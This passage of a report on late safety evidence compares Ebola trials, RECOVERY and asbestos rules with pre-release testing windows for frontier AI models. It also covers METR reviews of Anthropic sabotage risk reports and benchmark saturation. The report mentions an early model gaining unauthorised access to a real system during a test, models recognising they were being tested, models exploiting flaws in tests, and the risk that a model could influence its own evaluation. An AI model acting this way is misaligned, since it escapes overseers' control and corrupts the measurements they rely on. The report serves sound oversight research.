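| TKM-130803 | March to June 2015 | 14 | Stopped after 11 patients died |
| ZMapp | March to November 2015 | 72 | Promising but inconclusive |

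The five trials together enrolled 315 people, about 1 per cent of the number of cases. Only the ZMapp trial assigned patients at random to receive the drug or not, which is the most reliable way to tell whether a drug works. The other teams compared their patients with earlier ones or had no good comparison.

ZMapp is a mixture of three antibodies that had protected monkeys from Ebola. Researchers designed its trial for 200 patients but enrolled only 72, NEJM Journal Watch reported. This was partly because, according to Scientific American, the crisis was already waning by the time manufacturers could produce enough ZMapp for a trial. The review *Anti-Ebola therapy for patients with Ebola virus disease* reports that, among the 71 patients with usable data, 8 of the 36 who received ZMapp died (22 per cent), against 13 of the 35 who received only standard care (37 per cent). The researchers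 calculated a 91.2 per cent probability that ZMapp was better, but they had set the threshold at 97.5 per cent before the trial started.

With the missing patients, the result could well have been statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 15-point gap in death rates ran from 36 points in favour of ZMapp to 7 points against it. If the same rates had held in two groups of 100, a standard calculation would give an interval of roughly 2 to 27 points in ZMapp's favour. But the rates might not have held, because small trials often produce large differences by chance.

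Doctors got a practical answer to the question posed in 2014 only in the next big outbreak. A trial that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 compared four drugs in 681 patients. *Filovirus Neutralising Antibodies* reports that about half the patients given ZMapp died, compared with 35.1 and 33.5 per cent of those given two newer antibody treatments. Every patient received one of the four drugs, so the trial could not settle whether ZMapp was better than standard care alone, but it did show that doctors should use something else.

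The vaccine researchers also started late, but one of their trials succeeded. Their leading candidate, rVSV-ZEBOV, was well advanced before the trials began. *Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease* reports that a single dose had completely protected monkeys when given at least a week before infection. Three teams set out to measure whether it protected people. The Liberian team planned to start with 600 participants and add up to 27,570 more, according to *Conventional Wisdom versus Actual Outcomes*. Because there were so few new infections, that trial and another in Sierra Leone could measure only safety and immune response.

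The third team, in Guinea, used a design that needed far fewer infections in the general population. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains that whenever doctors confirmed a case, the team listed that person's contacts and the contacts' own contacts. It then chose at random whether to vaccinate this "ring" of people immediately or after 21 days. Because the rings formed around new cases, the trial moved to wherever the virus was still spreading. *Development of Pandemic Vaccines* reports that, among 5,837 participants, the team found no cases in the immediate-vaccination group once the vaccine had had time to work, an estimated efficacy of 100 per cent.

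The Center for Global Development points out that that figure's confidence interval reached down to 69 per cent, and that a stricter analysis put efficacy at 65 per cent with a wide margin of error. Still, the trial was the only one of the epidemic to produce a result people could act on with some confidence. The team published interim results in July 2015, and Guinea was free of Ebola by the end of December. When the disease reappeared there in March 2016, health workers vaccinated rings of contacts around the new cases, according to *Ring vaccination with rVSV-ZEBOV under expanded access in response to an outbreak*.

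### RECOVERY, 2020

The next emergency, COVID-19, tested whether researchers could start sooner. RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for hospital patients with the disease, enrolled its first patient nine days after the researchers submitted the protocol, according to *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* gives the later dates. Recruitment began on 19 March 2020, and by 8 June the trial had randomised 11,303 patients at 176 hospitals. On 16 June the researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid in use for decades, reduced deaths.

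The comparison behind that announcement involved 6,425 people, about 90 times as many as the ZMapp trial could evaluate. *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19* reports that 2,104 received dexamethasone at 6 milligrams a day for up to ten days, and 4,321 received usual care. Dexamethasone cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators, and *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Oncology Care and Clinical Trials* reports that this took 98 days to establish. Eleven days earlier, the same trial had found that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many doctors were already prescribing for COVID-19, did not work. That result was arguably just as useful, since it gave hospitals a reason to stop using the drug.

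The nine-day figure makes RECOVERY look slightly faster than it was, because it counts from when the protocol was ready. Counting from the World Health Organization's declaration of an emergency gives a fairer comparison. The WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency on 30 January 2020, and the first patient joined RECOVERY 49 days later. The first Ebola drug trial started about four months after the equivalent declaration, and the ZMapp trial about seven. RECOVERY's dexamethasone result still came too late for many people. First-wave deaths in Britain had peaked in April, two months earlier, so the result mainly benefited patients in later waves and other countries.

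Much of the trial's speed came from resources that existed before the pandemic. The National Institute for Health Research, which funds medical research in Britain, already ran a clinical research network, and *Lopinavir–ritonavir in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* credits the network with supporting the trial in all 176 hospitals. A health-data platform called DigiTrials helped the researchers find patients and collect results with little extra work for exhausted staff. The treatments in the first round were existing drugs, so the trial didn't have to wait for production to be set up. Peter Horby, one of the trial's two leaders, had seen the effects of a late start while working on Oxford University's Ebola drug trials, which enrolled 4 and 14 patients.

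The researchers also made good choices, keeping the protocol simple and writing it so that they could add promising treatments and drop them if the results were unfavorable. The trial could therefore begin before anyone knew which drugs deserved testing. *Dimethyl fumarate in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* lists many other drugs that the trial went on to test, including aspirin, colchicine and several antibody treatments.

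The Ebola researchers' delays were only partly due to poor preparation. Britain had a single national health service and a very large number of patients, whereas Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had few doctors, weak laboratories and ethics boards with little experience of reviewing trials. The National Academies list these shortages among the main causes of delay, along with slow contract negotiations. Better protocols alone would not have fixed them. But researchers also spent part of the autumn of 2014 debating whether random assignment was ethical in an epidemic, which they could have done at any time in the previous 38 years.

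### What was missing in each case

In all three histories, people acted too late, or nearly so, but the obstacle was different each time. With asbestos, the main problem after 1930 was inaction. The government had its own study, and more research would have helped only if it had changed the interests of the people resisting controls. With the Ebola drugs, the main problem was a lack of preparation. The drugs existed, and for several months there were patients to test them on, but nobody was ready to run the trials. The RECOVERY researchers also began knowing little about which treatments worked, but they had answers in three months, largely because the hospitals and data systems they needed were already in place.

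Mesothelioma is the clearest case of missing knowledge, the obstacle that Collingridge stressed. Preparation in 1931 could not have revealed a cancer that takes 40 years to appear. At best, officials could have reduced exposure for the reasons they already had and kept records of who had worked where. Even so, people would have learned more, sooner, if someone had followed up Deane's suggestion about comparing death rates.

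This gives a practical way to examine claims that safety evidence came too late. If the deciders already had the finding, as the British government did after 1930, they ignored evidence that had arrived in time. If they lacked it but an earlier start would have produced it, the problem was poor preparation, and work done in advance might have solved it. Outside evaluators who spend their whole access window agreeing contracts are in much the same position as the Ebola researchers. Collingridge's dilemma applies only if nobody could have obtained the finding in time.

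The same case can also change category over time. Asbestos began as a problem of incomplete knowledge, became one of inaction, and went back to incomplete knowledge when doctors noticed the cancers. Judging a century of policy as a whole hides when better decisions were possible.

### Reversible decisions and rules that stick

Collingridge advised people to assume that they would make mistakes and to prefer decisions they could correct, rather than rely on better prediction. A decision is easy to correct if a mistake shows up soon, does limited damage in the meantime, and costs little to fix. On this view, officials do not need to foresee a technology's effects as long as they can notice them in time to change course. Collingridge was in effect attacking his own second premise, since people can partly prevent entrenchment.

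RECOVERY is a good example of the approach. Its researchers did not commit to any particular drug, watched the data as they came in, and could stop giving a treatment as soon as it had failed. Asbestos shows where the approach breaks down, because reversing a decision does not always reverse its effects. A government that permitted its use in 1930 could have repealed the permission at any time, but the fibres would have stayed in people's lungs and in the walls of buildings. The approach also requires mistakes to show up soon, which they don't when the diseases they cause develop slowly.

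Reversibility is an argument for acting early as well as for caution, because adopting a rule on thin evidence is less dangerous if officials can easily change it. The objection is that early rules tend to stay in place. In a current example from Bengio and colleagues, some governments decide which AI models need extra risk management by how much computing power was used to train them. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when the models answer questions, which these thresholds do not count. A rule based on one year's technology may therefore miss dangerous models a few years later.

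The British asbestos rules of 1931 support the objection because they treated asbestos as a problem of dust in certain factories. Gee and Greenberg write that research then concentrated on factory workers, while people who installed insulation breathed more dust and had less protection. When the American doctor Irving Selikoff and his colleagues examined 392 insulation workers with at least 20 years' exposure, they found asbestosis in 339. The rules also encouraged a false sense of safety. In 1964, a study of workers in the regulated parts of one factory suggested that the dangers there might have been "completely eliminated", but too few years had passed for the cancers to appear.

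This does not mean Britain should have waited. Nobody was offering better rules in 1931, and the likely alternative was no rules at all. Conditions in the regulated areas did improve. The damage came from leaving the rules almost unchanged for 38 years, even though Doll and the South African doctors gave the government good reasons to reopen them in that time. Early rules need someone with the duty to revise them, and the inspectors who barely enforced these were unlikely to ask for stricter ones.

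Entrenchment is more worrying when an early decision makes it harder to collect the evidence that would correct it. This happened with favipiravir, the Ebola drug tested without a comparison group. In February 2015 the researchers released interim results that hinted at a benefit, and Guinea expanded use of the drug. It then became part of standard care for the Guinean patients in the ZMapp trial, including those who did not receive ZMapp. In June 2016 the government formally adopted it as standard treatment, although there was no reliable evidence that it worked, as the National Academies noted. Only a randomised trial in a future outbreak could settle the question, and the hint of benefit had already made it harder to ask patients to go without the drug.

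## Evaluations and the release of frontier models

Outside groups that test a frontier model before its release have far less time than the Ebola researchers, who lost their chance to test drugs over several months as the number of patients fell. The shortest testing window on record for 2026 is three working days, and the longest in recent years was about four weeks. Whether work done in that time can affect a release depends on when it happens in the company's process.

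### From training to release

During training, developers save and test copies of a model, known as snapshots or checkpoints. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, reports that the company tested several snapshots, including some without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The company then used the highest score that any snapshot had reached.

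| Step | What happened with Claude Opus 4.6 | Could a new finding change the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic tested successive snapshots | Yes |
| Outside access | Government and private evaluators tested early snapshots | Yes |
| Internal report | Three teams reported on dangerous capabilities, and a fourth criticised their report | Yes |
| Determination | The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided which safeguards the model needed | Until they decided (the decision date) |
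| Release | Customers got the model on 5 February, with the system card | No |
| Later documents | Anthropic's risk report and an outside review of it | No |

Anthropic did not publish the date of the determination, but it came after the fourth team had commented on the final version of the internal report. An outside finding probably had to arrive some days before 5 February to inform it. Outside evaluators therefore have to start on an early snapshot, which may differ from the model the public gets. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, addressed this by later confirming that its conclusions about an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 also appeared to hold for the final model.

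Some releases have more than one decision date. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June, when it gave its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners. The US government had asked for this limited start. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that it was meant to allow time to assess the models' capabilities, and that the public launch followed on 9 July. OpenAI kept testing in the meantime, so a finding that missed the preview could still affect the public launch 13 days later. OpenAI did not want the arrangement to become routine, and argued in its launch announcement that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems against attack.

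### How quickly models follow one another

The time available for testing also depends on how soon the next model is due. The table gives the intervals between some of the main releases of 2025 and 2026. Several of the dates come from the list of evaluation reports in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, since METR usually publishes on the day of release. For Claude Mythos 5 and 5.1, the table uses the dates of METR's summaries.

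| Developer | Releases | Days between them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | GPT-4.5 (27 February), o3 and o4-mini (16 April), GPT-5 (7 August), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (19 November) | 48, 113, 104 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | GPT-5.5 (April), GPT-5.6 preview (26 June), GPT-5.6 for the public (9 July) | about two months, then 13 |
| Google, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: experimental (25 March), preview (6 May), generally available (17 June) | 42, 42 |
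| Anthropic, 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September), Opus 4.5 (24 November), Opus 4.6 (5 February) | 56, 73 |
| Anthropic, later in 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 (9 June), Mythos 5.1 (1 September), Opus 5.5 (22 September), Mythos 5.2 (9 November) | 84, 21, 48 |

These figures overstate the gaps because the table leaves out some models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 compares it with GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5. Counting GPT-5.6, that makes five new versions in the 323 days from GPT-5 to the GPT-5.6 preview, or one about every nine weeks.

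Not every release needs a full round of tests, and Google carried some results over between versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. But models with similar version numbers can differ greatly. Opus 4.6 came out ten weeks after Opus 4.5, and METR thought it plausible that training and scale had changed enough between them that the older model's good behaviour could not provide strong assurance about the newer one.

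### How long outside evaluators get

Companies often don't publish how long evaluators had access to a model, and they aren't required to. The fullest public list is *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which the blogger miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked. It quotes the system card or evaluator's report for each entry, and its entries for Opus 4.6 match Anthropic's card. More recently, METR had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) for ten business days each, according to its own summaries.

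The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the natural standard for comparison. According to the passage miclchen quotes, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most of the risks and testing methods it covers. The last column below converts each window into business days. The conversion is approximate where the source gives only calendar days or weeks.

| Model | Evaluator | Documented time | Source | Business days (code: 20) |
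|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | miclchen, from the system card | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" | miclchen, from the system card and METR | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5 | METR | 3 weeks | miclchen, from METR's report | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week | miclchen, from the system card and a paper | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 2 weeks | miclchen, from METR's report | 10 |
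| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | miclchen, from the system card | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Anthropic | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days | miclchen, from the system card | 6 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR | 10 business days | METR | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | 10 business days | METR | 10 |

None of the windows in the table is listed as reaching 20 business days, but the GPT-5 window comes closest and may have reached it. METR wrote in its report on the model that access began four weeks before the release, which is exactly 20 business days if access lasted until the launch, but the public record doesn't show whether it did. METR had ten days with Anthropic's models in September 2026, which is half the European figure but over three times what the UK institute had with Opus 4.6 in February.

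A window shorter than 20 days does not necessarily breach the code, which describes 20 days as appropriate for most evaluations. A team that looks at one risk in a model much like its predecessor may need less time. The companies can also fairly reply that their own staff test snapshots throughout training, so the window for outside evaluators is only part of the total testing time. The list covers only disclosed windows, so it may not be typical.

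Frequent releases make longer testing windows harder to arrange. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 came out three weeks apart. METR could have tested each model for the two weeks before its release without overlap, but four-week windows would have overlapped by a week. A small team would have had to divide its staff between the two models.

Evaluators also need to finish some time before the launch, and the margins have been small. METR gave OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before its release and on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days before. In September 2024, METR's tests of OpenAI's o1-preview ended three days before the launch. If OpenAI decided on each release a full week before launch, all three sets of results came too late to inform the decision, but outsiders have no way to tell when it decided. A few days may be enough for a company to stop a launch over an alarming result, but they leave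 little time to investigate an ambiguous one.

### What a short window prevents

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that evaluators with more time can design tests for the particular model, find faults in those tests, and run them again. Evaluators are then less likely to miss a dangerous ability or report one that isn't there. False reports matter to developers because they may lead them to hold back a model for no good reason.

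The UK institute had three days with Opus 4.6, which was enough to run tests it already had and report the result in time for the release. It looked only for attempts to sabotage AI safety research and found none. It warned that it had tried a limited number of scenarios, had not tested other routes to harm, and might have missed misbehavior too rare for such tests to catch.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, could not reach a conclusion about Opus 4.6. It received one snapshot of the model on 24 January and another on 26 January, ten days before the release. Preliminary tests found nothing egregious, but the model often stated that it was being tested, so Apollo thought its existing tests could reveal little about how the model would behave in ordinary use. Learning more would have required substantial new experiments, which would have taken significant time to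 develop. Apollo therefore gave no formal assessment, and agreed with Anthropic to state that its work should not count as evidence either way.

Both reasons mattered. Another month of the same tests would have produced more doubtful results, whereas a better test, if one had already existed, might have worked within the ten days. A count of late reports also understates the problem, because it misses cases like this one, in which Apollo had no assessment of Opus 4.6 to publish.

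METR has run into similar limits. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do. The model did too well for the tasks to establish a bound, and METR would have had to develop harder ones. METR (2026) also tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in its family. A time horizon is roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The result was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts to exploit flaws in the tests as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

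In both cases METR still reached a conclusion before the release, partly because the developer had supplied other evidence. OpenAI shared benchmark scores, from which METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond existing models. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and METR used its own tests mainly as a supplement. This kind of information saves evaluators a great deal of time, but it also makes their conclusions depend more on the company they are checking.

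Giving outside evaluators more time would burden developers. Charnock and colleagues point out that staff have to supervise the evaluators, that wider access increases the risk of leaks, and that long evaluations can interfere with release schedules. They think that safeguards used in other industries could deal with most of the security risk, and that agreed standards would shorten negotiations. The effect on schedules is harder to avoid, because a company must either start outside testing earlier, on a less finished model, or delay the launch.

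Developers' own staff also face this pressure. Anthropic acknowledged in the Opus 4.6 system card that its staff, working "under time pressure", had used the model to debug the software for testing it. The company did not think this had created a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but it warned that a misaligned model could influence the system meant to measure it, and that hurried teams might accept changes they did not fully understand.

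### Deep Research and Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, public complaints about late safety work were mostly about missing documents. On 2 February, OpenAI launched Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes long reports, for subscribers to its most expensive plan. It published the system card on 25 February, as it extended the feature to cheaper plans. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had done safety testing and governance reviews before the first launch, and further testing of some risks before the wider one.

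On that account, the people who approved the launch had test results, and only the disclosure was late. The first subscribers used Deep Research for three weeks without being able to read what OpenAI knew about its risks. The extra tests came too late for the first launch but in time for the second, which OpenAI says was the one it had planned them for.

Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost the same length, but the evidence about testing is weaker. Its council's review of test data implies that at least some tests came before the release, but the card does not date them, so the case counts only as late disclosure. Google had called the March version experimental, and a company can reasonably publish less about a trial version than about a finished product. That argument would be stronger if the trial had been small, because anyone with access was using the real model.

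The usual defence in both cases is that publication is not the same as testing, and critics do go too far when they treat a missing card as proof that no tests were run. But publication also lets outsiders check the tests. Google corrected an error in its Gemini 2.5 Pro results that did not affect its conclusion, but outsiders could not have noticed a more serious error until the card appeared, three weeks after the launch.

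Some tests have continued after a model's launch. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, but according to miclchen's list, outside experts tried to provoke harmful behaviour from the model between early March and late June. The last six weeks or so of that work could not have informed the launch, although it may have concerned features that OpenAI had yet to switch on.

### The risk report for Claude Opus 4.6

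Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6 came late. Sabotage here means actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. When Anthropic released the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had found it difficult to judge whether the model was close to automating the work of a junior researcher, a level at which its policy required extra safeguards. It promised to write a sabotage risk report for every more capable model, so that complying with the policy would not depend on that judgement. It had already published a pilot in October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

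The dates come from Anthropic's card and from the appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*.

| Date in 2026 | Days after release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | 0 | Anthropic releases Opus 4.6, and writes that it has prepared the report and will publish it shortly |
| 11 February | 6 | Anthropic sends METR a draft, including passages it will withhold from the public |
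| 25 February | 20 | METR sends Anthropic a draft of its review |
| 3 March | 26 | Anthropic sends METR a revised report |
| 4 March | 27 | METR submits two reviews, one of each version, for Anthropic's approval |
| 12 March | 35 | METR publishes |

If Anthropic's statement of 5 February is accurate, its leaders could have read the argument before they released the model, and only the disclosure was late. The public can't confirm the statement, and the version METR received six days later was still a draft. METR's review, however, had not begun when the model came out, and no outsider had examined the full argument when Anthropic decided to release the model. Nothing in the public record suggests that Anthropic wanted the review before the release, so the review was not late by the strict definition, but it came too late to serve as an outside check on the decision.

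The review did find problems. Anthropic had relied on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, given better tools. METR pointed out that five of them had at first answered that this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after the company followed up. It worried that the follow-up might have pressured them. It also thought Anthropic's tests might have missed some misbehaviour, and recommended that the company monitor nearly all staff use of its coding tool, instead of about 10 per cent.

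Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and revised the report. METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. In both reviews, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, so an earlier review probably would not have stopped the release, though it might have led to closer monitoring from the first day.

METR agreed partly because of evidence that became available only after the release. In the summary it published on 12 March, METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. In a second review, of the section on automated research in Anthropic's wider February 2026 risk report, METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, and it agreed because of what people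 had learned since the release, including from METR's own tests.

This evidence came from public use after the release, so nobody could have had it by 5 February, however large their team or early their start. A faster METR review, finished by then, would have been less certain. The people who approved the release had to decide with less assurance than METR had five weeks later, and anyone who now cites METR's agreement to support that decision is relying on facts the company did not have.

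Companies can get limited evidence of how a model will behave in use before they release it. Anthropic studied how its own staff used Opus 4.6 and ran a small pilot with consenting outside customers. OpenAI takes past conversations with an older model, replaces the final reply with one from the new model, and counts how many replies break its rules. When it tried this with GPT-5.5, a model already in use, the estimates were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real rates, which is impressive for common problems. But the conversations come from people using the older model, so the method can't show what they will attempt with a stronger one, and very rare failures may not appear in the sample.

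Weeks without a known incident are also weaker evidence than they seem. In January 2026, before the release, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real computer system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but someone had configured the test wrongly. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a search of about 141,000 test transcripts had uncovered three similar incidents by 30 July but missed this one. The company found it in August, while gathering records to share with METR.

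That incident does not contradict METR's March statement, which was about public use, but it shows that a clean record can mean that nobody has looked in the right place. It is also the clearest example of late findings in the history of Opus 4.6. The company had the transcript in its files before the decision date, yet the finding was not ready until about six months after the release. Whether it would have changed the decision is unknown, but it would have belonged in the discussion of how the model behaves with access to real systems.

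### From the July models to Mythos 5.2

In 2026 Anthropic separated its main risk assessment from individual releases. In its February risk report, Anthropic explained that it publishes a system card with each release, but expected to publish a risk report every three to six months. A regular report can cover things that a card written for a launch may leave out, including models that only the company's staff can use. But on this schedule, a model can come out months before the next report.

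Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is an example. The company published it on 14 August to cover the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. One of its main subjects was Mythos 5, which METR had assessed on 9 June, 66 days before the report was published. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the danger from "very low" in February to "low".

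METR's reviews took even longer. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on 20 October, 67 days after the report and 97 days after the date the report covered. The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, though mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing.

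The review arrived after Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, far too late to inform the decision to release Mythos 5. If the reviewers had found a serious danger in the July models, Anthropic would have learned of it only after releasing both successors. The review was still in time for the next report, and Anthropic could still act on it because it had kept control of all these models.

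The review of the section on automated research took until 5 November, and this delay may have mattered more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But it thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which is meant to show that AI is speeding up AI research before the risk becomes serious. An early warning is much less useful if people learn 113 days later that it may have been due. The delay probably did little harm in this case, because the risk was still low and it was only plausible that the models had crossed the threshold.

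Developers can also reply that they can monitor a released model and restrict or withdraw it if something goes wrong. This is a good argument for a model that runs on the company's own computers. OpenAI planned to search for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards throughout the model's deployment and to fix those that people reported. Hiscott and colleagues also mention an earlier government directive that asked Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities.

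Releasing a model on thin evidence and catching any problems afterwards works only if the monitoring works. The Next Web reports that, according to the August risk report, Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its filters against biological weapons were switched off. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, which is too long for a company that relies on finding problems after release.

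The latest case is more encouraging. METR (2026) had recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 by 23 September, 47 days before Anthropic released the model on 9 November and about eight times the margin it had with GPT-5. METR considered the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. METR tested an early version, so the released model may have differed somewhat.

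METR then studied the same early version with much more internal information. It published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, four days before the release. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competing developers move faster.

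## Tests and studies overtaken while they are being made

METR's hardest software tasks proved too easy for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, just over four months after METR had enlarged its main set of tasks. Building a test takes months, and designers have to choose its difficulty before they know how good the models will be when it is ready. If they make it too easy, the test may be of little use to the people deciding, even if it is ready well before the decision date. Academic studies also go out of date, because a developer can replace a model several times between when researchers test it and when their paper appears.

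### A suite that lasted a few weeks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method behind METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and measures each task's difficulty by the average time of those who succeed. The model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and the time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 per cent. A five-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model works, and a model is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes.

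METR's method needs tasks that the model sometimes fails. If a model passes nearly everything, METR can tell that the model's time horizon is long but not how long.

*Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, enlarged METR's test suite from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. It acknowledged at the time that the newest models failed relatively few of the tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already calls the new suite "nearly saturated". Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), published in early March, describes it the same way. Cotra had predicted in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but seven weeks later considered that much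 too conservative.

| Date in 2026 | Days after the new suite | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 0 | METR publishes the suite; Claude Opus 4.5 has the longest horizon, 5.3 hours |
| 20 February | 22 | METR adds Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours |
| 5 March | 35 | Cotra, who works at METR, describes the suite as nearly saturated |
| 8 May | 99 | METR adds an early Claude Mythos Preview and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable |
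| 20 November | 295 | METR publishes results from longer and more open-ended tasks |

The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower bound equals the central estimate for Opus 4.5, so the suite could barely distinguish the two models. For Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours because, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR had no reliable public scale for the strongest models until November, 196 days after its warning.

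A saturated suite, in which the model passes every test, still shows the minimum the model can do. But a committee deciding on a release often wants to know what the model cannot do, and passed tests don't help with that.

Studies of people can also be overtaken when the participants change how they work. METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 on whether AI speeds up experienced software developers, and found that it slowed them down. In the follow-up, some developers refused to take part or held back work that they expected AI to speed up, so the follow-up probably understated the benefit. Many developers had also begun running several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on a single task hard to interpret. METR concluded that the design had become unreliable.

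### How high to aim

Suppose the best model's horizon is H when designers start work on a suite, the suite takes B days to build, and the horizon doubles every D days. When the suite is ready, the horizon will be H × 2^(B/D). METR estimated D at 131 days, using models released since 2023. At that rate, if the suite takes a year to build, the horizon will be about seven times longer when it is finished than when work began (2^(365/131) ≈ 6.9).

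The table applies this to designers who started in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was 5.3 hours. The last column adds a second year, for a suite meant to stay useful for twelve months after it is ready.

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in a year | Horizon when ready | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Models since 2019 | 3.6 times | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| 161 days | Since 2023, slow end of the interval | 4.8 times | 26 hours | 120 hours |
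| 131 days | Since 2023, central estimate | 6.9 times | 37 hours | 250 hours |
| 107 days | Since 2023, fast end of the interval | 10.6 times | 57 hours | 600 hours |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 17 times | 92 hours | 1,600 hours |

On the central estimate, a suite whose hardest tasks take people 37 hours would be too easy on its first day, because the best model would already pass about half of the hardest tasks and most of the others. To last a year, the suite needs tasks of about 250 hours, or six working weeks, and preferably some longer ones. It also needs shorter tasks, because METR can't estimate the ability of a model that fails every task.

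If the true doubling time is 89 days, a suite built to a 250-hour ceiling will last just over four months after it is ready, instead of a year. If it is 196 days, the suite will last about two years, although nobody will learn much from its hardest tasks at first. Designers should plan for faster progress than they expect. This means spending some money on tasks that no model can do yet, but those tasks become useful later, whereas a suite that starts out too easy only becomes less useful as models improve.

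The doubling time looks fairly reliable. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data allowing for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. A 10 per cent error would mean that horizons grow by a factor of between 5.8 and 8.6 in a year. The horizons themselves were less stable, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about five months of progress at the 131-day rate.

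The choice of which models to include matters more than those errors, as the gap between 196 and 89 days shows. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives a reason for caution about the faster figures. It used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, which may have made the trend look faster than it would have on evenly spaced tasks.

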